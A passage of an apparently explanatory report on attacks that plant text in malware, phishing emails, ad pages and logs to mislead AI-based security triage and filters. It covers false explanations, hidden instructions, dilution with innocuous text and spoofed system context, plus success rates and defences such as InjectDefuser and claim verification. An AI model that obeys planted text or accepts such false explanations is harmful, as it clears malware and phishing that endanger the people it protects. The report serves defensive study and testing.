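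This approach exploits the limited size of the model's context window, so it does not depend on the model accepting any claim in the text. The evidence collector already has to handle this limit because large legitimate files can also exceed it. When the model can read only part of a file, some systems might give a verdict based on that part, while others might mark the file as incompletely analyzed.

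Some publishers of malicious skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents such as OpenClaw, also try to hide text from reviewers. VirusTotal published *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* in October 2026, in connection with its analysis of 35,878 skills. That is the total number analyzed, not the number of malicious ones.

The text in FRUITSHELL and Skynet was meant for the examining model to read, whereas a publisher who hides instructions in a skill wants the reviewer to miss them and the user's agent to follow them later. The hidden text is the attack itself, and if the reviewer never sees it, a benign verdict may be correct for the rest of the package. OpenClaw's marketplace automatically approves skills that receive that verdict.

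Skills also normally contain sentences addressed to an AI model, because their purpose is to instruct an agent, so the presence of such sentences doesn't help identify a malicious skill. In a reverse shell, a sentence like this is out of place, and one was enough to expose the fake npm extension. A reviewer of a skill has to judge what the instructions would make the agent do.

### The Talos census

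Single cases do not show how common these practices are. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CAIRN, a research toolkit that Talos has used to try to count them. CAIRN searches records about files, including the strings extracted from them, their behavior in a sandbox and the labels that antivirus products gave them, without needing to download or run the files. It has up to 24 filters for traces of AI, such as the web addresses of AI providers, and one filter looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. Pattern-matching rules then sort the results by whether they only contain traces of AI, combine those traces in a way that suggests operational use, or match a known malware family.

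In October 2026 Talos reported 84 distinct samples containing natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis. The samples were collected from January 2025 through July 2026 and belonged to four families, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Security companies often give the same malware different names, so these samples may overlap with other cases in this section.

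The families range from simple to advanced. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) mentions both plain comments asking a model to ignore a file and text tailored to specific language models. In addition to carrying such text, MANTLEMAZE exploits flawed drivers, the programs that connect an operating system to hardware, to disable the security software on a victim's computer.

Talos also found that attackers copy from one another. In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, its note to AI models appeared word for word in nine other scripts, none of them a variant of FRUITSHELL. Talos attributes these scripts to at least four distinct actors. ROZESHELL, a more advanced collection of scripts, includes the note. Check Point Research had described malware writing as conservative, with authors often reusing old code because it works. The copying shows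 that several authors thought the note worth including, but not that they had checked whether it worked. Copying the note takes no real effort, so it can be worth including even if it rarely works.

Eighty-four samples in a year and a half is very few, given that VirusTotal can receive thousands of new Apple programs alone in a single day. But the census is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how common the practice is, because CAIRN can find only files that somebody has collected and whose text appears in the records it searches. A filter for text addressed to AI systems will also tend to miss a false explanation worded as an ordinary remark to another programmer.

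### How often the text worked in tests

In the Talos tests that Fetterman reports, the most effective techniques produced a result that favored the attacker in roughly 35% of runs. This is the most substantial published figure on how well text from real malware works, though it is easy to misread.

Cadieux's summary gives 35% as the rate for the techniques in general, while Fetterman's report gives it as the rate for the best of them. If Fetterman's wording is more accurate, the typical technique had a lower rate. The figure is a share of test runs, not of samples or victims. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a file that gets a favorable result once may not get one again. The figure therefore doesn't show that 35% of the malware in the census would get past a working SOC.

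The figure also needs a baseline, because models miss some attacks that contain no text addressed to them, as Canale's simulated SOC showed. The effect of the text is the difference between the results for the same malware with and without it. If a model clears 35% of the files with the text, the text made a large difference if the model would have cleared 5% without it, but very little if it would have cleared 30%.

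Results also depend on the model, the instructions around the evidence, and what counts as a success for the attacker. A benign verdict is a success under any definition. A refusal is a success only if the system then lets the file through or leaves it waiting, so a test that counts every refusal as a success overstates the danger to a SOC that sends refused files to an analyst.

Even with these reservations, 35% is high enough to matter, because an attacker who sends many files needs only some to get through, and adding text takes very little work. The figure is also much higher than the Skynet test alone would have suggested, but the two results are compatible. Check Point Research tried one badly written request on two models, while Talos was reporting on the best techniques it had found.

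### Intent and effect in real attacks

There is strong evidence that the text in these files was meant to influence automated analysis. It has no function when the malware runs, and much of it addresses an AI system directly or imitates its working environment. It is uncertain how serious some of the developers were, since FRUITSHELL may have begun as a testing tool and Skynet looks like a prototype. There is less doubt about UAC-0099, which used its script in an attack on a real target.

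Evidence that such text works is much scarcer, and news coverage can obscure this. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, presents the deception as fact, but Socket, whose researchers analyzed the malware, wrote only that the text could deceive scanners in weak pipelines. The notes to *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, an episode of the podcast Beers with Talos, discuss AI in malware more generally and say that it takes considerably more investigation to establish whether any of it works.

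No published report on these cases has shown that such text caused a loss in a real deployment. To show this, investigators would need to find an organization whose triage system examined the malicious item, establish that the text changed the verdict, and trace the loss to what the system did as a result. The reports on Hades describe a campaign built to steal credentials but do not connect any theft to a misled model. Many developers install packages that no AI system has examined, and in those cases the text would have had no effect.

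*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) presents an analysis of AI-linked malware by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 of the 405 samples Unit 42 studied reached production endpoints, meaning computers in everyday use, according to *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026). This suggests that much AI-linked malware is still experimental. But the category is far broader than malware with text for AI analysts, and includes programs that merely exploit the names of AI products, so the figure does not measure how often such text reaches a victim or how often it works.

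The lack of documented losses is less reassuring than it may seem, because the known cases are ones that somebody caught. If the text succeeds, the system closes the item as harmless and an analyst may never look at it. Even if the victim later discovers the intrusion, investigators would still have to find out why the model judged the item harmless. They could do so only if the SOC had kept the prompt, the model's answer and a record of which model it was using. They could then run the item several times with the attacker's text and several times without it, and see whether the verdict changed.

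## Phishing emails and web pages written for AI filters

A phishing email or web page has to persuade a person, but an AI model may now block it before that person sees it. If the attacker adds text to influence the model, the person could notice it and recognize the fraud. This is less of a risk with malware, because victims rarely look at the text inside a program before running it.

### What the recipient sees and what the model reads

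The source code of an email or web page can contain text that does not appear on the screen, or that people are unlikely to notice, but a model that receives the source gets all of it. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) calls this difference "perceptual asymmetry". ReversingLabs describes a test by the security company Forcepoint in which an email summarizer received 1,009 characters while the recipient saw only 537.

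Some attackers hide text in phishing emails to manipulate AI assistants, which summarize or act on a person's email after a filter has let it through. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign analyzed by Barracuda, an email security company. The emails contained a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting, and hidden text that could make the recipient's assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a fraud from the same month in which financial controllers received fake invoices for about $88,000, with hidden instructions for any AI agent handling their email. These attackers wanted an assistant to promote or act on a message, whereas an attacker who targets a filter wants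 it to judge the message benign.

Microsoft (2026) found a campaign that used the gap in the opposite way, to hide text from filters while keeping it readable to the recipient. Its researchers had written a search rule to find hidden instructions for AI systems. On February 8, 2026, the rule matched about 21,000 emails, and the next day more than 1.3 million. Nearly all the new matches were business-loan scams that used invisible characters to break up telltale words, much as spammers once did with punctuation. The messages the researchers sampled contained no instructions for AI.

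The scammers did this on weekdays for about three months. It seems to have gained them little against Microsoft, whose other protections, such as checks on the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of an email and extract the text from the picture, which gives the filter the same words the recipient sees.

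The loan scams made up about 96% of what the rule flagged, so counting every match as a prompt injection would have included millions of attacks that did not exist.

### Instructions and innocuous text

Attackers sometimes hide instructions that tell the filter what verdict to give. They also hide innocuous text in the hope that enough of it will dilute the suspicious parts of the message. Spammers did the same to naive Bayes filters, but a language model can detect that the added text is unrelated to the rest of the message.

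Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime, published two examples of dilution in May 2026. One was a fake cloud-storage renewal notice with text from a real Adidas newsletter. The other posed as a health insurance announcement and included a passage from a romance novel, perhaps so that a filter would classify the email as a story sent to subscribers. Sublime's product caught both. It flagged the storage scam for impersonating a brand, using urgent language and suspicious links, and coming from an unfamiliar sender. In the insurance email, Sublime's AI analyst also flagged the irrelevant story.

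Bertiger and Wescott call dilution a kind of prompt injection, although it contains no instruction. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* treats the two separately, because a defender who looks only for hidden text can miss an instruction written for an AI. The definition strongly affects how common prompt injection in email appears. Bertiger and Wescott say the direct commands that make headlines make up less than 1%, apparently of the prompt injection they see rather than of all email.

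Counts of dilution vary enormously. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in the week of the interview. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports more than a million phishing attacks with such text between April and July. The two figures may be compatible, since one case can go out to many thousands of people. But hiding innocuous text is an old trick that also works on older filters, so we can't tell from Barracuda's figure how many senders were targeting language models. Legitimate email often contains hidden text too, as Mimecast points out, so hidden text alone is not enough to identify an attack.

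Bertiger and Wescott think dilution could turn a suspicious verdict into a benign one if the hidden text is rich enough and the other warning signs are weak. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but added that he could imagine a situation in which it would.

### Campaigns that addressed the filter

SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example of a phishing email that gives AI filters direct instructions. The email, from September 6, 2025, posed as an invoice from Booking.com. Its hidden text told language models to classify it as benign and falsely explained it as routine business. The email also contained irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that check a message's language. Its attachment exploited Follina, a Windows flaw patched in 2022, to download more malicious code, which also contained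 text for AI models.

StrongestLayer, another email security company, found the email. SC Media states that the attack used prompt injection to bypass AI scanners, but it does not identify a scanner that judged the email benign or say how many people received it. StrongestLayer's chief technology officer, Muhammad Rizwan, told SC Media that security tools often clean their input better than general chatbots do, but are susceptible to the same attacks because the underlying technology is similar. His comments suggest that such an email could work, but they do not show that this one did.

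TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* describes another campaign, which combined fake warnings about expiring passwords with hidden text aimed at AI defenses. The campaign's infrastructure closely resembled that of an earlier Gmail scam, so the attackers may have added the hidden text to a scheme they were already running.

In June 2026 Sublime reported a more elaborate attempt in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026). Emails from compromised business accounts asked recipients to review a document and led them to a page that stole their passwords. The hidden text imitated browser data and an AI model's own commentary. Like the fake system messages in macOS.Gaslight, it was apparently meant to make the model mistake the attacker's text for part of its working context. Scholten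 and Filar say the imitation browser data may have had another purpose, such as identifying the phishing kit. Sublime's AI analyst flagged the emails as malicious, and the hidden text was one of the main reasons.

Web pages have carried similar text. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) documents a scam page, first reported in December 2025, that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text told AI ad-review systems to approve the page. In a heading, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but it later states that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites, reports in *Adversarial deception* (2026) that in March 2026 it found scripts on its own platform that tried to manipulate its detection systems in a similar way.

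Sublime, StrongestLayer, Barracuda and Mimecast all sell email security, so they benefit from publicity about a threat their products stop. They also mostly publish attacks they caught, so Sublime's success with these samples is weak evidence of how other companies' filters would perform.

### The *Clouding the Mirror* experiments

Reports on campaigns cannot show how often such text changes a verdict, because nobody knows what the verdict would have been without it. Koide and colleagues, at the Japanese telecommunications group NTT and Tokyo Metropolitan University, compared verdicts on phishing web pages with and without such text.

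The test pages imitated the login pages of ten heavily impersonated brands, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each page had one of 25 messages inserted in one of eight places, which gave 10 × 25 × 8 = 2,000 pages. Each model received a page's source code, screenshot and web address, and had to decide whether the page was phishing. The addresses were random strings of letters, which should have made the decision easy. Without any inserted text, every model recognized all ten pages as phishing in each of five trials.

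Some of the messages gave a false explanation, for example that the page was for security training. Others tried to make the model adopt a different role, refuse the task, answer in an unusable format or exhaust its capacity. The researchers recorded each answer yᵢ as true (phishing), false (not phishing) or null (missing or unusable), and calculated the attack success rate over N pages as

ASR = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ ≠ true],

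where the bracketed term counts 1 for every answer other than true. A refusal or a broken answer therefore counts as much as a benign verdict, which overstates the danger to a system that sends such pages to an analyst. Twelve of the 25 messages aimed at disruption of this kind. In several cases the model's explanation still mentioned signs of phishing although its answer was unusable.

Koide and colleagues tested three ways of prompting the models. The standard prompt asked whether the page was phishing. The advanced prompt, based on their earlier work, gave detailed instructions for examining the address, appearance and code. The third was their defense, InjectDefuser.

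| Model | Standard | Advanced | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The models made no mistakes on the original pages, so the inserted text must have caused nearly all of these failures. Detailed instructions helped GPT-5 a great deal but made Grok 4 Fast worse, so they are not a dependable defense.

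False explanations were the most effective kind of message. With the standard prompt, they succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. This fits Canale's results with false explanations in alerts. Being good at reading screenshots did not always help a model, because it could then also read more of the attacker's messages, including text that a human visitor would overlook.

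The researchers also ran 200 tests that manipulated only the text in the web address. With the standard prompt, attack success rates ranged from 0% against Gemma 3 to 33.5% against Grok 4 Fast. In a smaller test, they gave the models narrower tasks from existing phishing detectors, such as deciding whether a page asks for login details or naming the brand it imitates. The attacks succeeded in 2.5% to 25% of cases, but each task used only 40 pages, so 2.5% is a single page.

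### How InjectDefuser works

InjectDefuser first marks a trust boundary around the page's source code, using identifiers that an attacker cannot predict and so cannot imitate. It then prompts the model to treat everything inside the boundary as untrusted data and to ignore any instructions or claims about education, research or demonstrations. It also splits the web address into its parts, which makes the page's real domain easier to see.

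The second measure is a lookup. The software identifies the brand a page appears to represent, retrieves that brand's real domains from a list, and adds them to the prompt. The model can then compare the page's address with information the attacker did not write. Koide and colleagues made the lookup optional because somebody has to keep the list up to date, and the lookup cannot help with a brand missing from the list.

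Finally, the software checks the model's answer. It repairs small formatting errors and treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation. The experiments tested these measures together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The researchers then tried the attacks on 25 real phishing pages. They chose pages that every model had recognized under all three prompts, and made nine altered versions of each, 225 in total.

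| Model | Standard | Advanced | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% |

InjectDefuser again had the lowest rate for every model, but GPT-5's rate with it rose from 0.3% to 8.9%, or about 20 of the 225 pages. The two tables are not directly comparable, because the test on real pages used only three kinds of message, including the false explanations that had worked best. Still, 8.9% is probably the better guide to what a defender could expect, since real pages vary more than templates.

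A defense can also look effective because it makes a model more likely to flag any site, harmless or not. To check for this, Koide and colleagues ran the system on 250 harmless, little-known websites. With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1.2% of them, slightly fewer than with the standard prompt. Gemma 3 flagged 25.2%, up from 6.5%, so some of its improved resistance probably came from flagging more sites of every kind. GPT-5 took an average of nearly 15 seconds per site with InjectDefuser, including about three seconds for the defense's own processing. The defense added less than a tenth of a cent per site in basic model costs.

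Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites for text of this kind and found no clear examples aimed at language-model phishing detectors. They present their results as evidence that the attack is possible, not that it is common. They tested only simple, single messages, and an attacker who could revise a page after seeing the verdict might do better. On the other hand, newer models have replaced all four they tested. The wide differences among the four suggest that a defender should test the model in use rather than rely on any of these rates.

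### Phishing reworded by AI

An attacker can also have a language model reword the visible part of an email, in which case the recipient and the filter read the same text. The rewording can remove the clumsy grammar and stock phrases that some detectors check for.

In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten phishing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for results no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on AI-written messages than on human-written ones. SecureNet, the best on human-written messages, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The two sets of messages differed in more than authorship, so this comparison cannot show that AI writing caused the drop.

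A second test avoided that problem by using three rewrites of the same 1,600 phishing messages. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mostly replaced words with synonyms, but 0.46 when a model could rewrite more freely. Another detector, ScamLLM, fell from 0.57 to 0.01 between the same two conditions. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, improved from 0.23 to 0.42.

Chen and colleagues also took AI-written phishing messages that SecureNet had caught and compared those that PhishingV3, the best industrial detector, had missed with the rest. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the missed messages, and references to accounts or requests for information were also rarer. A conversational style made no significant difference. These are correlations, but they suggest that PhishingV3 relied on explicit warning signs that rewriting can soften without changing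 what the email asks for. Chen and colleagues recommend detectors that model what the sender wants the reader to do rather than how the request is worded.

Legitimate senders use AI too, which makes wording even less useful for identifying phishing. In human-written mail, phishing contained more of the persuasive techniques the researchers measured, such as appeals to authority, than harmless messages did. This difference largely disappeared in AI-written mail because harmless messages had also become more persuasive, often by a larger margin than phishing had.

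Detection also depends on which AI model wrote the phishing message. Chen and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.4, the same prompts for writing phishing messages, and SecureNet's score ranged from 0.19 to 0.64 across the six. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing from one model, while a simpler detector caught 87.8%. But the simpler detector's overall score on those messages was just 0.20, so it probably flagged a lot of legitimate mail too.

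Most of the academic detectors in that benchmark are small models trained for this kind of task. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested three general-purpose models instead. They took phishing emails that all three models had caught, had GPT-4o rewrite them in professional language with better grammar, and kept 189 of the results. They separately measured how many of 170 legitimate English-language emails the models wrongly flagged.

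| Model | Reworded phishing missed | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 24.1% |

The models that missed less phishing also flagged more legitimate mail. Grok-3's perfect score may therefore owe more to a tendency to flag any email than to a better ability to recognize phishing. Unfamiliar wording can also make a model flag more mail. When the researchers translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, the share of legitimate mail that Claude Sonnet 4 flagged rose from 2.4% to an average of 24.1%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

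Hasan and colleagues then added prompt injections to the reworded emails, using six messages that asked for or asserted a safe verdict. GPT-4o missed 1.1% of these emails, Grok-3 1.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 2.9%. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, these rates are lower than without the injections. If the tests were otherwise identical, the injections made the emails look more suspicious, as similar text did for the fake npm extension that Koi Security caught.

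In another test, a single instruction added to 1,000 phishing emails appeared to fool Grok-3 12.3% of the time. That figure may include emails that Grok-3 would have missed anyway, because the researchers had not limited this set to emails it had already caught.

These rates are far below those in *Clouding the Mirror*, partly because Koide and colleagues counted unusable answers as successes for the attacker, whereas Hasan and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. The injections also differed. The email tests used blunt demands or assurances that the message was safe, while the most effective web page injections gave the model a reason to believe a suspicious page was harmless.

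## False explanations that a model accepts as evidence

AI companies train models to resist commands in a file, which conflict with the developer's instructions, but a false explanation doesn't change the model's task. The model examines the file as instructed and still finds the suspicious features, but uses the attacker's explanation to interpret them. Legitimate software also does much of what malware does, such as contacting a remote server, so the verdict often depends on the purpose the model attributes to the program.

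*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) examines how seized devices are analyzed. It points out that false evidence may also mislead a human examiner, whereas only a model would follow a planted instruction.

Existing defenses mostly deal with injected instructions. Breitinger and colleagues report that spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, has cut the success rate of such instructions from over 50% to below 2%. But marking a statement as untrusted does not establish whether it is true.

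Software that searches for prompt injections can also miss false statements. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that a small detector trained to recognize injected instructions caught only 0.7% of passages that simply stated false facts, down from 14.3% before the training. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through deception. Detecting these attacks is as hard as detecting a lie, and the detector often lacks the necessary context.

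### The ALIBI experiment

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, September 2026), from 78ResearchLab in Seoul, reports how much a false explanation can affect malware triage. The team took 50 malicious Windows programs from a public malware collection and added text to each that falsely presented it as legitimate software. The text never runs and does not hide any of the program's suspicious features.

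An evidence collector extracted the metadata, imports and readable strings from each file. A model then returned a verdict, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a short explanation. Each model examined each file once, and the researchers did not adjust the text in response to the verdicts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 35 of the 50 original files malicious and gave the other 15 less severe verdicts. Choi and colleagues used only the 35 files judged malicious to calculate success rates. Gemini judged 30 of them benign when the researchers added the false explanation, and none when they used direct commands instead.

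Canale found a similar contrast in simulated security alerts. Fixed commands made a small Gemini model dismiss one more attack and had no effect on Gemini 4, but false explanations misled both.

Choi and colleagues report two attack success rates. The strict rate counts only files whose verdict changes from malicious to benign, while the soft rate counts every downgrade, including those to benign. If Bᵢ is a file's verdict without the false explanation and Aᵢ its verdict with it, then

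strict rate = (files with Bᵢ = malicious and Aᵢ = benign) / (files with Bᵢ = malicious)

soft rate = (files with Bᵢ = malicious and Aᵢ ≠ malicious) / (files with Bᵢ = malicious).

The possible verdicts were the usual four, with unknown ranked below suspicious because it does not lead to any immediate action by an analyst.

| Model | Windows, strict | Windows, soft | Linux, strict | Linux, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
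| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 88.6% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.9% | 0% | 7.5% |

*TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), a study of malware triage with language models, points out that a strict success, in which the model judges malware "benign", does the most damage because the file leaves the analysis queue. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never made this error, and most of their downgrades were to "suspicious".

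The soft rates for GPT and Claude may overstate the effect of the false explanation, because Choi and colleagues compared both models' verdicts with Gemini's original verdicts instead of the models' own. A file that Gemini called malicious and GPT rated suspicious from the start therefore counts as a downgrade, even though GPT's verdict never changed. GPT rated nine files suspicious both with and without the false explanation, though some of these may not be among the 35.

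### Lower confidence behind the same verdict

A false explanation can also lower a model's stated confidence without changing its verdict. GPT's confidence fell by 0.074 on the ten files it judged malicious both times and by 0.068 on the nine it judged suspicious both times. Claude's confidence fell by 0.019 on 20 files that it continued to call malicious. These drops are statistically significant. Gemini's confidence did not change on the four files it still judged malicious.

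A log that records only verdicts would not show this. It could matter in a SOC that blocks files automatically only above a certain confidence, or one where analysts open the most confident verdicts first. But a drop of 0.019 would rarely change what happens to a file, and even a drop of 0.074 would do so only if the confidence was near a threshold.

The scores are also a crude measure, because the model writes them itself when asked how sure it is. Canale trained several small triage models that gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, because all their training examples gave that number.

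### Whether the explanation fits the evidence

Choi and colleagues adapted the false explanation to Linux and repeated the experiment with 40 malicious Linux programs. Gemini judged 16 of the programs benign. GPT downgraded only one and Claude three, but neither judged any benign.

The researchers think the explanation suited the Windows malware better, because much of what those programs did could plausibly be part of the legitimate software they claimed to be. Many of the Linux programs looked more like malware that takes over routers and other connected devices, and the claimed purpose explained less of their behavior. This suggests that the models' verdicts depended on how well the explanation fit the other evidence. If so, the risk is greatest for malware that behaves much like legitimate software, which is already difficult to classify.

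However, the experiment did not isolate this cause, because the Windows and Linux files differed in many other ways. The rates are also not fully comparable, because the Linux rates cover all 40 files, while the Windows rates cover only those that Gemini had first judged malicious.

A model may also resist a false claim better if it can check the claim. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, gave eight models 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability. Some versions included comments falsely stating that the code was safe or that a security team had approved it. These comments had no statistically significant effect on any model. Detection rates ranged from about four percentage points lower to five points higher than without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had believed most of the false explanations in Choi and colleagues' test, found 91.9% of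 the vulnerabilities with or without the comments.

Thornton's models had the complete code, usually 15 to 60 lines, and could compare each comment with the code it described. In the malware test, Gemini had a list of imports, some metadata and the readable strings, which may not have included anything that contradicted the false explanation. The questions also differed, because code either contains a particular vulnerability or it doesn't, while whether a program is spyware can depend on who installed it and why.

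Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not adapt them to the models, so the results may not hold against a more persistent attacker. In an unrelated paper also called *ALIBI* (2026), adaptive comments consistently led models to withhold correct vulnerability reports.

### How far the results apply

The Windows rates are imprecise because they come from only 35 files. Thirty successes out of 35 are compatible with a true rate between about 70% and 95%. The zeros for GPT and Claude are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so they do not show that either model is immune.

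The models also had less information than many real systems provide: only static evidence, with no record of what the program did in a sandbox and no independent check of its signature. Choi and colleagues do not claim that a false explanation alone would defeat sandboxing, signature checks or a human analyst who reverse-engineers the program. They inferred that the altered programs still worked because they had left the executable code unchanged, but did not run the programs to confirm it.

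The alterations also unexpectedly hid some files from conventional antivirus software. Windows Defender detected 39 of the 50 original Windows programs but missed ten of those 39 after they were altered. It does not interpret the text as a model does, so Choi and colleagues attribute the misses to changes in the file characteristics that its detection rules rely on. Security teams therefore can't assume that conventional antivirus software will catch every file that misleads a model.

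Google has since retired Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that performed worst. Google (2026) restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September. Since December 1, it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The 85.7% rate is therefore evidence of what can go wrong, not an estimate of how current models would perform.

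Canale's experiments offer some evidence about newer models. An automated attacker wrote false explanations into the alert fields that a real attacker could control, and tried again if the model did not dismiss the alert. Canale excluded attacks that the models had dismissed without manipulation.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the smaller model, dismissed 22% of the remaining attacks after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt, and the figure was still 17% after four, the most attempts Canale allowed against that model. The two models were about equally vulnerable to a first attempt, but repeated attempts helped the attacker only against the smaller one. These percentages are rough, since 17% is only four of 24 attacks.

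### Telling a model to distrust claims

An obvious defense is to warn the model. Choi and colleagues wrote a prompt warning Gemini 2.5 Pro that an attacker controls a file's strings, section names and metadata, and that any claims in a file about itself need verification. The prompt did not mention the type of false explanation used in the experiment. They then ran the 35 Windows files through the model again, with and without the warning.

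| Verdict on the 35 files | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29 (82.9%) | 15 (42.9%) |
| Unknown or suspicious | 2 (5.7%) | 7 (20.0%) |
| Malicious | 4 (11.4%) | 13 (37.1%) |

The warning prevented 14 benign verdicts and caused no new ones, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Gemini still classified 15 of the 35 malicious files as benign after being told not to trust claims in them. Some models also remained vulnerable to false pretexts on phishing pages after being instructed to distrust web page content.

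Thornton also tried a skeptical prompt, which told the models to treat all comments as untrusted and base their analysis on the code. With the standard prompt, the false comments had caused 14 misses, cases where a model found a vulnerability in the code without comments but not in the commented version. The skeptical prompt reduced these to four. A third prompt, which required the models to trace data flow step by step, reduced them to ten. Thornton suspects that the fixed procedure made it harder for the models to notice unexpected problems.

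None of these tests measured whether a skeptical prompt leads to more false positives. Choi and colleagues tested no harmless programs, and Thornton tested no secure code. Legitimate software also contains descriptions of what it does, and a model that discounts all such descriptions may start flagging harmless programs.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found evidence of this problem in a different setting. They gave six models simulated workplace conversations in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. In some versions, one source supported its estimate with statistics that were impossible given the data it described.

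The models often recognized the problem when they examined the claim alone. Claude Opus 4.5 always noticed when a source gave an impossibly small margin of error for the retention rate. In the full conversation, it questioned the same error only 15% of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases it still endorsed the source. Across the six models, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of methods increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. A triage model also has to combine several kinds of evidence, so being able to spot a false claim in isolation may not help it much.

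Pradhan and Goley measured a source's influence on a scale where 0 means the model followed the other sources and 1 means it followed that source. A general instruction to think critically had little effect. The most specific prompt, a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for, reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.28. But it also reduced the influence of valid statistics from 0.68 to 0.50.

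The researchers conclude that prompting made the models more suspicious in general rather than more discerning. GPT-5.4 was a partial exception. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on it fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. But a defender could not rely on this result, because writing such a checklist requires knowing in advance what errors the false claim will contain.

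### Checking claims outside the model

Choi and colleagues conclude that the model should not have to decide whether a file's claims about itself are true. If a string names a well-known publisher, ordinary software can check whether that publisher signed the file. The evidence collector can then label the claim for the model as verified, unverified or contradicted by other evidence. The model still interprets the file, but it can distinguish the attacker's claims from the defender's findings.

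They did not test this design, because their evidence collector does not produce such labels. Thornton's study offers indirect support. When the models also received warnings from a conventional code scanner and had to check them, the overall detection rate rose from 92.5% to 96.9%, and they found 27 of the 57 vulnerabilities they had previously missed. Thornton attributes those misses to the difficulty of the code, not to the false comments, so the result shows that independent evidence helps but does not measure how well it protects against deception.

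Removing all of the attacker's text can also make detection worse. When Thornton deleted all comments before the review, DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%, the same rate as on code that never had comments. In malware triage, the strings in a file may include the address of the attacker's server or the text of a ransom note, so deleting them could remove some of the best evidence against the file.

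Outside checks will also leave some claims unresolved. Many legitimate programs are unsigned, and a new company may not appear in any database of known publishers. The triage system then has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

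## How the form of the model's answer affects its exposure

A triage model can produce a label, a written summary, a recommended action, or a list of claims that fixed rules turn into a verdict. The same misleading text can do much more damage with some of these outputs than with others. A label can be wrong in only a few ways, but a summary can also mislead by leaving things out. A wrong recommendation can lead a person or a program to do something harmful, or to do nothing during an attack.

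Much of the evidence on this comes from security logs, the records that computers keep of logins, web requests and other events.

### Log fields that attackers can write

The defender's logs contain a lot of text from outsiders. A web server typically records the address each visitor requested and the user agent, a line of text in which the visitor's browser identifies itself. The visitor's software supplies both. Logs also record the usernames people try, even when the login fails, so an attacker can write to a log without breaking into anything. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that in cloud storage, whoever uploads or requests a file chooses the name that appears in the log. The provider should record that name exactly, because altered entries would be poor evidence.

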